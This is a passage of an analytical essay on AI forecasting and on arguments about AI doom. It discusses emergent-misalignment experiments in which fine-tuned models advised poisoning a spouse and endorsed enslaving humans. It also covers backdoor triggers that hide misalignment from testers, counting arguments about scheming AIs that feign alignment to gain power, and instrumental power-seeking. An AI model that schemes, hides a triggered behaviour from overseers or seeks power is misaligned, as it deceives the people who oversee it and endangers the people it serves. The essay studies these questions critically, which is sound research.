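| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
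| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact. The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where forecasters underestimated the score by 20 points. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, though faulty tests may partly explain that miss. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. That many faulty tests would lower even an excellent programmer's score.

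The more striking error was that the forecasters underestimated revenue. The starting figure was out of date, but even tripling a better one, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion. They expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than humans would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030, and Epoch AI found that this half predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected the machines later. Forecasting benchmarks well for a year is therefore little evidence that someone's long-range view is right.

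The Forecasting Research Institute has run longer exercises. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Among them, specialists and superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate prediction, did equally well overall. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the institute's newer panel of experts, who make repeated forecasts about AI, including METR's time horizon. In another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the institute said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

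The best-known forecast of fast progress, by contrast, overestimated the pace. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence, all during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the quantities forecast for 2025 moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June, though its annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly beat the forecast of $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

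The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category instead. They also found an error in a graph they had circulated. METR's horizon for 80% success was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace their model had actually implied. The forecasters graded their own predictions, although they published the figures behind the grades. The exercise tests predictions only for the period before 2027, while the scenario's most important claims concern 2027 and after.

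The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 year-ahead forecasts since 2018. This 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each event looked beforehand. A forecaster can score much higher by predicting only events that already look likely, but those forecasts are much less informative.

Over longer periods, one wrong number can ruin an otherwise sound forecast. A LessWrong reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted Scott Alexander's retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243.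 Cotra had said she was least sure of this part. She is a capable forecaster who finished third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey.

### The insecure-code experiment

Another reader of the AI 2027 grading complained that people can strictly grade predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but not claims about whether a model is aligned. The forecasters had this problem with their own prediction that 2025 would bring no unprovoked outburst as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. When xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", they couldn't decide whether it counted, because users had partly prompted it.

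An experiment gives a cleaner test, because researchers know what they trained the model on and can compare the result with what they expected. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, some of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, described a result that Betley called "a totally accidental finding", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They had been studying whether models know things about themselves that their training data never states. They had fine-tuned a model (trained a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset) on examples of risky choices, and it described itself as "risk-seeking", although the word "risk" appeared nowhere in the data.

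The researchers next assembled 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with an undisclosed security flaw. They fine-tuned several models on these, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. As expected, the trained GPT-4o wrote insecure code, and rated its security at 15 out of 100. It rated its own alignment at 40. The researchers wondered whether something was wrong, and the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused, but it gave strange answers to harmless questions. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it told a user who was fed up with her husband to poison him.

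On eight open-ended questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after this training and almost never before it. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues picked these eight questions afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. That is still high for a model that had only learned to write bad code, but the model answered most questions normally.

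The controls, which The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes, narrow down the cause:

- Training on secure code in reply to the same requests produced no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough by itself.
- When the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes, the effect disappeared, even though the assistant's answers were identical. What mattered was apparently what the answers implied about the assistant who gave them.
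- A *jailbroken* model, which the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests, behaved differently. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often, yet gave more malicious answers to innocent questions. A loss of the habit of refusing therefore doesn't explain the result.
- A model that learned to write insecure code only after a certain trigger appeared in the prompt was misaligned only when the trigger was there. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

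Misalignment also depended on the amount of data and on the model. There was little misalignment with 500 distinct examples. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it less often, and GPT-4o mini showed hardly any unless someone asked it for code.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence than recollections, because the researchers couldn't adjust their opinions to a known outcome. After the results were out, one expert who commented for Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI* described writing insecure code as immoral and unprofessional in itself, which makes it seem less surprising that a model trained to write such code would also give bad advice.

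### Explanations after the event

Other groups soon produced the same effect in other ways. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in each area produced broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money. Rewarding bad advice through reinforcement learning had a similar effect, even without example answers to copy.

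Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after training. They found a pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", that in ordinary text was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. On this account, pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and training on bad answers makes it more likely to imitate one of the nastier kinds. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's measured misalignment to zero. A later OpenAI paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, complicates the account by reporting that training on bad answers also weakens other, more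 helpful patterns.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training, so the model behaves more like its original pre-trained version. In tests on Qwen models, the misaligned model and the pre-trained one gave similar probabilities to a harmful answer that the normal assistant suppressed. OpenAI found some evidence against this idea when a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training, and wasn't broadly misaligned to begin with, became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But that version had received other post-training that could erode, so the result doesn't rule out erosion.

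*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for predictability in its title. It measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average of the training data in the model's internal representations *before* the harmful training. Prompts that lay closer got more malicious answers afterwards. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that a closer prompt always got a more malicious answer. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activity inside a model before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

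Li and colleagues also dispute the persona account. They found that rewriting the same material as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment. When they took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse. This is real progress, but Li and colleagues already knew that such training causes misalignment, so they were predicting which prompts would show it most rather than foreseeing the effect itself. They also chose the internal layer that gave the best correlation for each model, although the pattern held across many layers.

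The effect may not be general. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 openly available models, both with more than 200 billion weights. It also tended to appear late in training, and stopping earlier avoided it in 71% of affected cases while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Li and colleagues produced misalignment in models with 14 to 32 billion weights, so no single size threshold applies to every method of producing it.

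Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that reported rates depend on the questions, which AI model judges the answers, and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. They tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that two models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. They consider it an open question why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

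*Conditional misalignment* (2026) contains a result similar to the one about scaling. As the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training mix rises, overall misalignment rises steadily, but misalignment on single questions sometimes peaks and then falls, or appears suddenly at some threshold. For behaviour as for ability, averages over many questions seem easier to predict than results on any single question.

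### What a forecaster can take from this

That resemblance makes the contrast between capability and behaviour a little unfair. The successful capability forecasts are mostly about averages, while the insecure-code result was one specific outcome of one experiment. Researchers are also more likely to write up a fine-tuning run that goes wrong in a strange way than the many that go as expected. Behaviour may therefore be more predictable than the published surprises suggest. But none of these studies offers anything like a scaling law for behaviour, a formula fitted to small models that could predict how a much larger one will treat people.

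The experiment supports the pessimists' premise that training doesn't reliably give a model the aims its developers intended. It doesn't support the further claim that a model will form a settled aim that conflicts with human survival, because the model was malicious in only a minority of its answers, and Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, described such models as incoherent. Optimists can point out that 120 examples undid the damage. But the researchers found the damage by chance, and an ordinary test would have missed it in the model with the hidden trigger.

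Forecasts of AI capabilities have also erred in both directions. Results beat expectations on Cybench and revenue but fell short on SWE-bench Verified and most of AI 2027's numbers. These errors are a reason to widen the range of dates for superintelligence on both sides of the median forecast.

All of these forecasts were about systems that people could test, retrain or switch off. None of the resolved cases includes a superintelligence or a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe so far does little to show which camp is right, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect one only after somebody builds a superintelligence.

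## The argument from the space of possible minds

Pessimists also argue that very few possible minds would care about people, so the one we build probably won't either. This argument is old and doesn't depend on how accurate past forecasts have been.

Its most persistent critic also named its conclusion. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, used "Scary Idea" for the belief that anyone who develops advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about an involuntary end to the human race. People at Yudkowsky's institute held this belief, but Goertzel couldn't find a clear argument for it in anything they had written, so he put one together himself. In the full text, which IEET carries, it has four premises:

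- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with only roughly human values would probably soon lose respect for ours.
- Once AI reaches a certain level a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce an AI with no respect for people's right to exist.

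Goertzel thought the argument made sense if you accepted the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible. He doubted the second, because human values have changed a great deal over time and already take many forms, which suggests they are fairly robust. He considered a hard takeoff possible but couldn't estimate the odds, and he had no strong sense of how one would turn out.

In his 2015 review, Goertzel reduced the argument to three steps. The first is that many possible minds are much more powerful than humans and indifferent to us. The second is that it is "possible/highly probable" that the AIs we create, and their descendants, will be indifferent too. The third is that advanced AIs that are indifferent to us will probably do us harm. Goertzel gave two alternatives in the second step because he thinks the argument depends on which one is true. The "possible" version is hard to deny,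 but it implies only that disaster could happen. The "highly probable" version leads to an alarming conclusion, but it needs more support than the first step provides, because the fact that many indifferent minds are possible doesn't show that we would build one.

He is also unsure about the last step. He says we can't know whether very advanced AIs would go somewhere we can't detect and leave us alone, any more than ants can predict whether people settling a new continent will destroy their colonies. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since settlers usually do destroy them.

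In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded part of the complaint. He said that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom came closest to supplying one. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final one. The thesis is about what is possible and gives no probability for any combination. It is as useful to optimists as to pessimists, since it implies that a superintelligence could value human welfare.

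Bostrom makes a separate claim that bears on likelihood. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discusses a passage in which he says it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only calculating the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Goertzel complains that Bostrom gives no evidence for this. Even if it's true, it matters only to the extent that developers build whatever is easiest, or end up with it by accident.

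Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that instrumental goals such as acquiring resources would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom says "likely" but doesn't put a number on "many", and his thesis doesn't cover which final goals our AIs will have. An AI devoted to human welfare would also seek resources, but it would use them to help people.

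The two theses imply that a superintelligence with inhuman goals is possible and might well compete with us for resources. The theses don't give the probability that we would build one. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, one of the sources of the convergence idea, predicted that drives such as resource acquisition would appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". So the likelihood of these drives depends partly on what developers do.

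### Possible and likely

Goertzel objects that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible in principle, which he thinks nobody should care much about. He points out that classical thermodynamics allows your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and we don't spend much time worrying about that. He also doubts that minds have a single "level" of intelligence, since some kinds of mind may suit some goals and be hopeless at others. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he proposed a rival *interdependency thesis*, which holds that in the actual world different levels of intelligence go with different probability distributions over final goals.

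He makes a similar complaint about instrumental convergence. A "wide range" of goals could mean 90% of them or 0.01%, and he says nobody knows enough to give even a rough number. Muehlhauser replied that the thesis rests on how planning works. Intelligent systems work out which steps lead to their goals, so they'll notice that resources help, and a superhuman one would look for a way around any hard-wired rule that stopped it from getting them. This is a good reason to expect a planner with an ambitious goal to seek resources, but it doesn't show how many of the AIs we build will be such planners or what their goals will be.

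Goertzel and Muehlhauser also argued about whether a superintelligence could have a stupid goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into a picture of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the universe and revise its own goals. Muehlhauser couldn't see why the system would revise the Mickey Mouse goal, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had and would expect fewer Mickey Mouses if it stopped wanting them. Goertzel answered that following explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so any real mind probably runs partly on other processes and can drift from its goals. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said that the institute had none for its view either.

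Goertzel thought calculating pi was another goal too simple for a superintelligence. A reader objected that plenty of people happily spend their lives on pi, proving things about it, finding faster ways to calculate it and building special computers to do so. These people show that an intelligent mind can find pi absorbing, but not that a mind could care about nothing else, since they presumably care about other things too.

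Another reader of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's exchange thought the pessimists had made a tactical mistake by naming and defending orthogonality. This reader put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system's intelligence reveals something about its goals. That seems right if the question is only whether a clever AI could have terrible goals. It doesn't help someone who says an AI almost certainly will have terrible goals, because that person also claims to know how goals are distributed.

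### A mind that somebody builds

Goertzel's main objection is that people won't pick an AI at random. He recalls raising it in 2010, when Anna Salamon of the institute gave a guest lecture to a class he co-taught at Rutgers. By his account, she said that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity, because a mind picked at random would have effectively no chance of being friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and that some people wanted to give an AI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like way of thinking, then raise it carefully and bring it into society. Salamon then said that the risk was at least above zero and that the stakes were high, which is a much weaker claim than her first.

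In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel describes future AIs as our "mind children". He says they will come from a very biased distribution of minds, ones that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

How much this helps depends on how strong the bias is. Suppose that one possible mind in a million is acceptable, meaning that people would survive its rise and keep control of their future. Under a blind draw the odds of getting one are about 1 to 1,000,000. Training changes the odds by a factor, which is how many times more likely it makes an average acceptable mind relative to an average unacceptable one:

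odds after training = odds under a blind draw × training factor

If training favours acceptable minds by a factor of 10 million, the odds become 10 to 1, or a probability of 10/11 (about 91%). If it favours them by a factor of only 100,000, the odds are 1 to 10, or a probability of 1/11 (about 9%). Acceptable minds are equally rare in both cases. Both factors sound enormous, and I doubt anyone could tell them apart by intuition.

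The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the rarity of friendly minds is compatible with either forecast until someone estimates the training factor. Goertzel is right that a taught mind is not a random one, but the mind in the second case is taught too, so his objection doesn't supply that estimate.

The factor could even be less than one if training favoured the wrong minds. Goertzel himself worries about systems built to maximise one company's profits or one army's success. He also accepts that an AGI with human-friendly goals would probably end up with different ones if it were free to modify itself. The training factor would therefore have to cover what the system eventually becomes, as well as what it is like when its makers finish building it.

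### What training leaves undetermined

In theory, a little training could increase the ratio of acceptable to unacceptable minds by a factor of ten million. If each round removed half the remaining unacceptable minds and none of the acceptable ones, 24 rounds would increase the ratio by a factor of 2^24, or nearly 17 million. Real models go through far more than 24 rounds of adjustment.

Pessimists answer that later rounds may not remove anything, because training can reject a mind only for what it does during training. Suppose one unacceptable mind in 100,000 behaves well throughout. Then ten of every million unacceptable minds survive, alongside the single acceptable one. If each survivor is equally likely, the probability of getting an acceptable mind is again 1/11, and more training of the same kind won't change it.

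Yudkowsky and Soares argue along these lines. They compare friendly minds to winning lottery tickets, which suggests a random draw, but on their companion website they explain an AI's unintended aims by saying that "there are many ways to perform well in training". So they can accept that a built mind isn't a random mind and still say that its builders haven't chosen its aims. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of their book, objects that they support this with an analogy to evolution rather than a theory that data could refute. That is a serious weakness in a claim of near-certainty, because the risk depends on how many bad minds get through training and how likely each one is, and an analogy can't establish either.

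*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this reasoning. If there are many more Xs than Ys, then "absent any strong reason to expect Ys", we are much more likely to get an X. People disagree mostly about whether we have such a reason.

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, used a counting argument in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power for aims of its own. An honest system needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it can do well in training as a way to get what it wants later. So "more" schemers are possible than honest systems, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

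Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers by showing it 992 sums out of a possible 100 million. The number of rules that fit those 992 sums and give some answer between 0 and 19,998 to every other sum is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008. Nearly all of these rules are useless on new sums, yet networks trained this way do learn to add. If the number of rules determined what a network learns, the network would instead have memorised its examples and failed at everything else, a fault known as *overfitting*.

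Belrose and Pope cite a study by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the useless rules. The researchers trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks were close to the ones that ordinary training produces, and had nearly perfect scores in training but scored less than 53% on new cases, where guessing would score 50%. The ordinary network scored 98.5%. Ordinary training must therefore favour some solutions over others extremely strongly.

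Belrose and Pope blame the argument's error on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that you should give every outcome the same probability if you have no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how you divide up the outcomes. If you divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%. Outcomes you can imagine also aren't always equally likely, since you can imagine a die at rest in any orientation, but it almost never balances on a corner.

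One of several good replies to their post was that they had counted rules when they should have counted settings of the network's weights. A simple rule corresponds to more settings than a complicated one does, so counting settings would lead someone to expect the network to learn addition. Another reader asked why counting was still needed if the simplicity of each rule already determined what to expect. Counting works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance of winning, but it can mislead when some possibilities are more likely than others. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible guess about its chance of landing heads is wrong, yet you can be confident that the true chance is close to 0.6.

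Another reply, which I find the most convincing, was that scheming differs from overfitting. A network that has memorised its examples fails on new ones, so its developers find out. A schemer would do well on new examples too, because it understands what the developers want to see. Success at addition therefore shows that training finds the right behaviour, but not why the system behaves that way. This reply assumes that the AI is already able to scheme, and its author agreed that the count would provide negligible evidence about systems that can't.

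A simpler case shows that training can leave open which goal an AI learns. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an AI on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. It learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in about 2 per cent of the training games fixed the problem. Pessimists can cite this as a case of good performance concealing the wrong aim. Optimists can reply that the aim took little to correct, although the correction depended on someone thinking to move the coin.

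Carlsmith defends a weaker version, which he calls "hazy" and admits isn't especially principled. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about his tastes, you should take seriously the idea that he ate Chinese food, though perhaps without giving it a probability of exactly 1,000/1,101, or 91%. Your estimate should change a lot if you learn that he loves Mexican food, but not much if you learn that he chose golf over the town's many cinemas. Carlsmith says that good evidence about which systems training prefers could likewise quickly outweigh the count.

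On this view, a counting argument gives you reason to worry when you know little, but it weakens as you learn more. It can't justify near-certainty of disaster. Belrose and Pope face a similar problem when they conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but to show that it's that unlikely, they need positive evidence that training disfavours schemers. They offer some, including that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it spots a chance to escape. But they present this evidence very briefly and promise a fuller treatment elsewhere.

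### Minds without a fixed goal

Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a goal to count. They think it learns many habits that are triggered by different situations, and that people may then describe some of the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor once asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, either aim would feed the frog, so natural selection doesn't favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope say it doesn't need to, and that training similarly only has to produce good behaviour in the situations an AI is likely to meet. That reasoning works for a frog in a pond, but one in a laboratory full of black pellets might starve, and pessimists expect a superintelligence to face choices unlike any situation in its training.

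Goertzel's version of this objection concerns Bostrom's examples of *perverse instantiation*, in which an AI achieves its literal goal in a way nobody wanted. An AI told to make us smile paralyses our faces into permanent smiles, and one told to make us happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Goertzel thinks these examples rule out some simplistic designs that give an AI an explicit goal or reward to maximise, but don't show much about AI in general. He suggests that another kind of AI might absorb human values gradually from its dealings with people, though he grants that it could still learn the wrong lessons.

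His alternative picture comes from David Weinbaum (Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They define *open-ended intelligence* as a process in which many different interacting agents reach progressively higher levels of coordination, forming new, larger individuals. The process isn't directed by a goal set in advance. Their examples include evolution, the growth of a brain, beehives, slime moulds and human societies.

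On this view, a mind still has goals, but the process creates, changes and sometimes drops them. Goertzel compares this to a child's development. A child learns new facts and skills, and also comes to care about entirely different things, because of both what it has already become and what it meets in the world. Weinbaum told Goertzel that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other". If so, you can't simply insert a desire for paperclips into a superintelligent mind, because the mind and its desires would have developed together.

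This is a real challenge to the idea that any intelligence can be paired with any goal. It's also quite vague, and it doesn't imply that the goals that develop will be good for us. Goertzel calls evolution, one of its main examples, extremely cruel and wasteful. A mind that can outgrow a silly goal could presumably also outgrow its affection for people. And developers may not build minds like this. Goertzel says his own OpenCog system is far more goal-driven than any human, although he expects its formal goals only to guide it.

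He uses the same outlook to attack the idea that a superintelligence would try to preserve itself. Imagine a contest between two AIs. One can create any successor it likes, while the other will create only successors that continue its own identity. The first has more options, so it will probably win, and self-preservation turns out to be a handicap. He may well be right about that. But then the winners are whichever systems produce the most powerful successors, and those would presumably still need energy and raw materials. (Goertzel doesn't expect a simple contest of this kind, and Muehlhauser says the case for instrumental goals never depended on one.)

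### Does intelligence bring compassion?

If intelligence and goals develop together, it matters a great deal which goals come with high intelligence. In 2010 Goertzel thought that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, which would discourage a mind from crushing other sentient beings, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite. By 2025 he was much more confident. He argued that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate. Humans, he said, feel for a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do because their greater intelligence lets them empathise with beings unlike themselves.

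Dogs and lizards differ in more than intelligence, so the comparison between animals is only suggestive. Mammals feed their young and many live in groups, so their warmth may come from family and social life. Octopuses are clever, mostly solitary, and sometimes eat each other. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay suggested that a social animal needs empathy almost as much as eyesight, but they saw no reason to expect empathy to extend to beings that played no part in the animal's evolutionary history, or to appear at all in a mind that engineers designed.

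Humans are mixed evidence that greater intelligence makes a mind safer for others. We probably have the widest sympathies of any animal, but we also kill other mammals by the billion for food. Greater intelligence has increased both our concern about doing harm and our ability to do it. For people to be safe around a superintelligence, its concern for them would have to be strong enough to keep it from using its abilities to harm them.

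Others in the discussion mentioned psychopaths, who can be intelligent while feeling little for other people. A defender of the link between intelligence and empathy replied that human psychopaths aren't intelligent enough, and don't live long enough, for their lack of empathy to end up hurting them. That may be true, but it would mean that no human could count as evidence against the claim.

This defender's own reason was that a truly intelligent agent would see the value of cooperating indefinitely. When asked how much empathy he had for an E. coli bacterium, he said zero, because he can't play positive-sum games with one. His answer concedes most of what the pessimists need for their argument, since they worry that a superintelligence would have as little use for us as he has for the bacterium.

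Under the economic principle of *comparative advantage*, even an AI that is better than people at everything can gain by trading with them, because time it spends on one job is time it can't spend on another. But as several participants pointed out, this shows only that trading with people is better for the AI than ignoring them, not that it is better than replacing them. Suppose a person's work is worth 10 units to the AI, after subtracting the effort of dealing with someone so slow, and the AI could use the land and energy supporting that person to produce 1,000 units. An AI that cooperated only for its own gain would then replace the person to get the extra 990 units, though a compassionate one would not.

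Goertzel also says that language models already show that intelligence and values are intertwined, because training can meaningfully influence how they behave. The effect of training seems to me to be better evidence for Goertzel's other claim, that the people who build an AI have some influence over its values. In the insecure-code experiment, small datasets were enough to turn the same model malicious and back again, so its intelligence can't have determined its values.

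## What each stage of training shows about risk

To learn how strongly training favours acceptable minds, one has to look at what developers do to a model at each stage and how the model behaves afterwards. Thinking about which minds are possible can't reveal this. Amodei complains that pessimists reason from theory rather than from this kind of evidence.

Amodei accuses them of treating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as definitive proof. The argument is that an AI rewarded on many different tasks will pick up a general habit of acquiring power. In his experience, the way models generalise from millions of training environments has repeatedly surprised their builders. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often a clean-sounding story turns out to be wrong.

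He says one of the most important hidden assumptions is that an AI pursues a single narrow goal and works out everything else from it. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that pre-training on human writing leaves a model with a wide range of humanlike characters, or *personas*. He believes, but does not present as established fact, that post-training selects among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. Post-training can also teach the model how to go about a task, much as an accountant who needs to balance the books looks for the missing invoice and doesn't consider forging one, even if that would be quicker. The power-seeking argument, by contrast, assumes that the AI has only a goal and will choose whatever means work best.

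He also says, in a footnote, that the argument's other hidden assumptions should make people less worried about this one story and more worried about behaviour nobody has anticipated. He accepts a more moderate pessimism, in which models develop many strange behaviours, some fraction of them coherent and persistent, and some fraction destructive. In a very capable system, a behaviour that was coherent, persistent and destructive could threaten everyone. An AI might act out the science fiction in its training data, conclude that humanity deserves extermination for its treatment of animals, or decide that it is playing a video game in which the winner eliminates all the other players. It might even seek power because it has the personality of a villain who enjoys power, rather than because it has worked out that power is useful.

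Amodei can, without contradicting himself, use unpredictability both as an argument against confident pessimism and as a reason for concern. But we can infer very little about the size of the danger from his moderate version of the argument for concern. He calls the probability of misalignment "measurable" but doesn't offer a measurement. If one in ten strange behaviours persists and one in ten of those is seriously destructive, we should expect one dangerous behaviour for every 100 strange ones. If the fractions are one in 100 and one in 1,000, we should expect one for every 100,000.

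### Pre-training

Pre-training supplies most of a model's knowledge and, according to Amodei, its stock of characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog, gives the fullest version of this account. In its example story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict how the story continues, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. In the paper's analogy, the pre-trained model is an author, and the assistant that people later talk to is one of the author's characters.

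Pre-training could cause misalignment if the model became an agent with its own aims instead of only predicting text. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, estimated in early 2024 a 5–10% chance that this would become a catastrophic problem as developers scaled up pre-training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he lowered his estimate to 1–5% because much larger models had still turned out to be predictors rather than agents.

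Some LessWrong commenters on Hubinger's post aren't convinced. One argues that a system can be both a predictor and an agent, and that a good enough predictor would come to care about many things besides its current prediction. Another thinks that agency is hard to learn and that its first signs are now appearing. The evidence so far fits Hubinger's view, but it doesn't rule out a change at some larger scale.

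The stock of characters a model learns from pretraining is a more immediate concern, because it includes villains. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought, in which it reminded itself not to reveal its secret goal, and let it continue. It named making paperclips, the standard example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had encouraged this, and think the model was drawing on familiar portrayals of AI. The researchers had practically asked for a secret goal, so the response isn't evidence that Claude has one. But it does suggest that a model may draw on such portrayals when it has to work out how an AI behaves.

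They also cite a more direct test by Tice and colleagues (2026), who changed how often descriptions of AI behaviour appeared in the pre-training data. More descriptions of badly behaved AIs led to a worse-behaved assistant after post-training, and more descriptions of well-behaved ones led to a better assistant. This gives developers some influence over a model's character even at the earliest stage. (It also means that books predicting an AI catastrophe are, in a small way, training data.)

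### Post-training

According to Marks and colleagues, post-training examples act somewhat like evidence about what sort of person the assistant is. Training on an answer to a request makes the assistant more like someone who would answer that request in that way. This would explain emergent misalignment, since someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious.

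Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the assistant is malicious, and a malicious assistant is 20 times as likely as a decent one to supply insecure code that nobody asked for. After one example of such code, the odds are 20 to 99, or about 17%. After a second, they are 400 to 99, or about 80%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would be about equally likely to supply it, and the odds would stay near 1 to 99.

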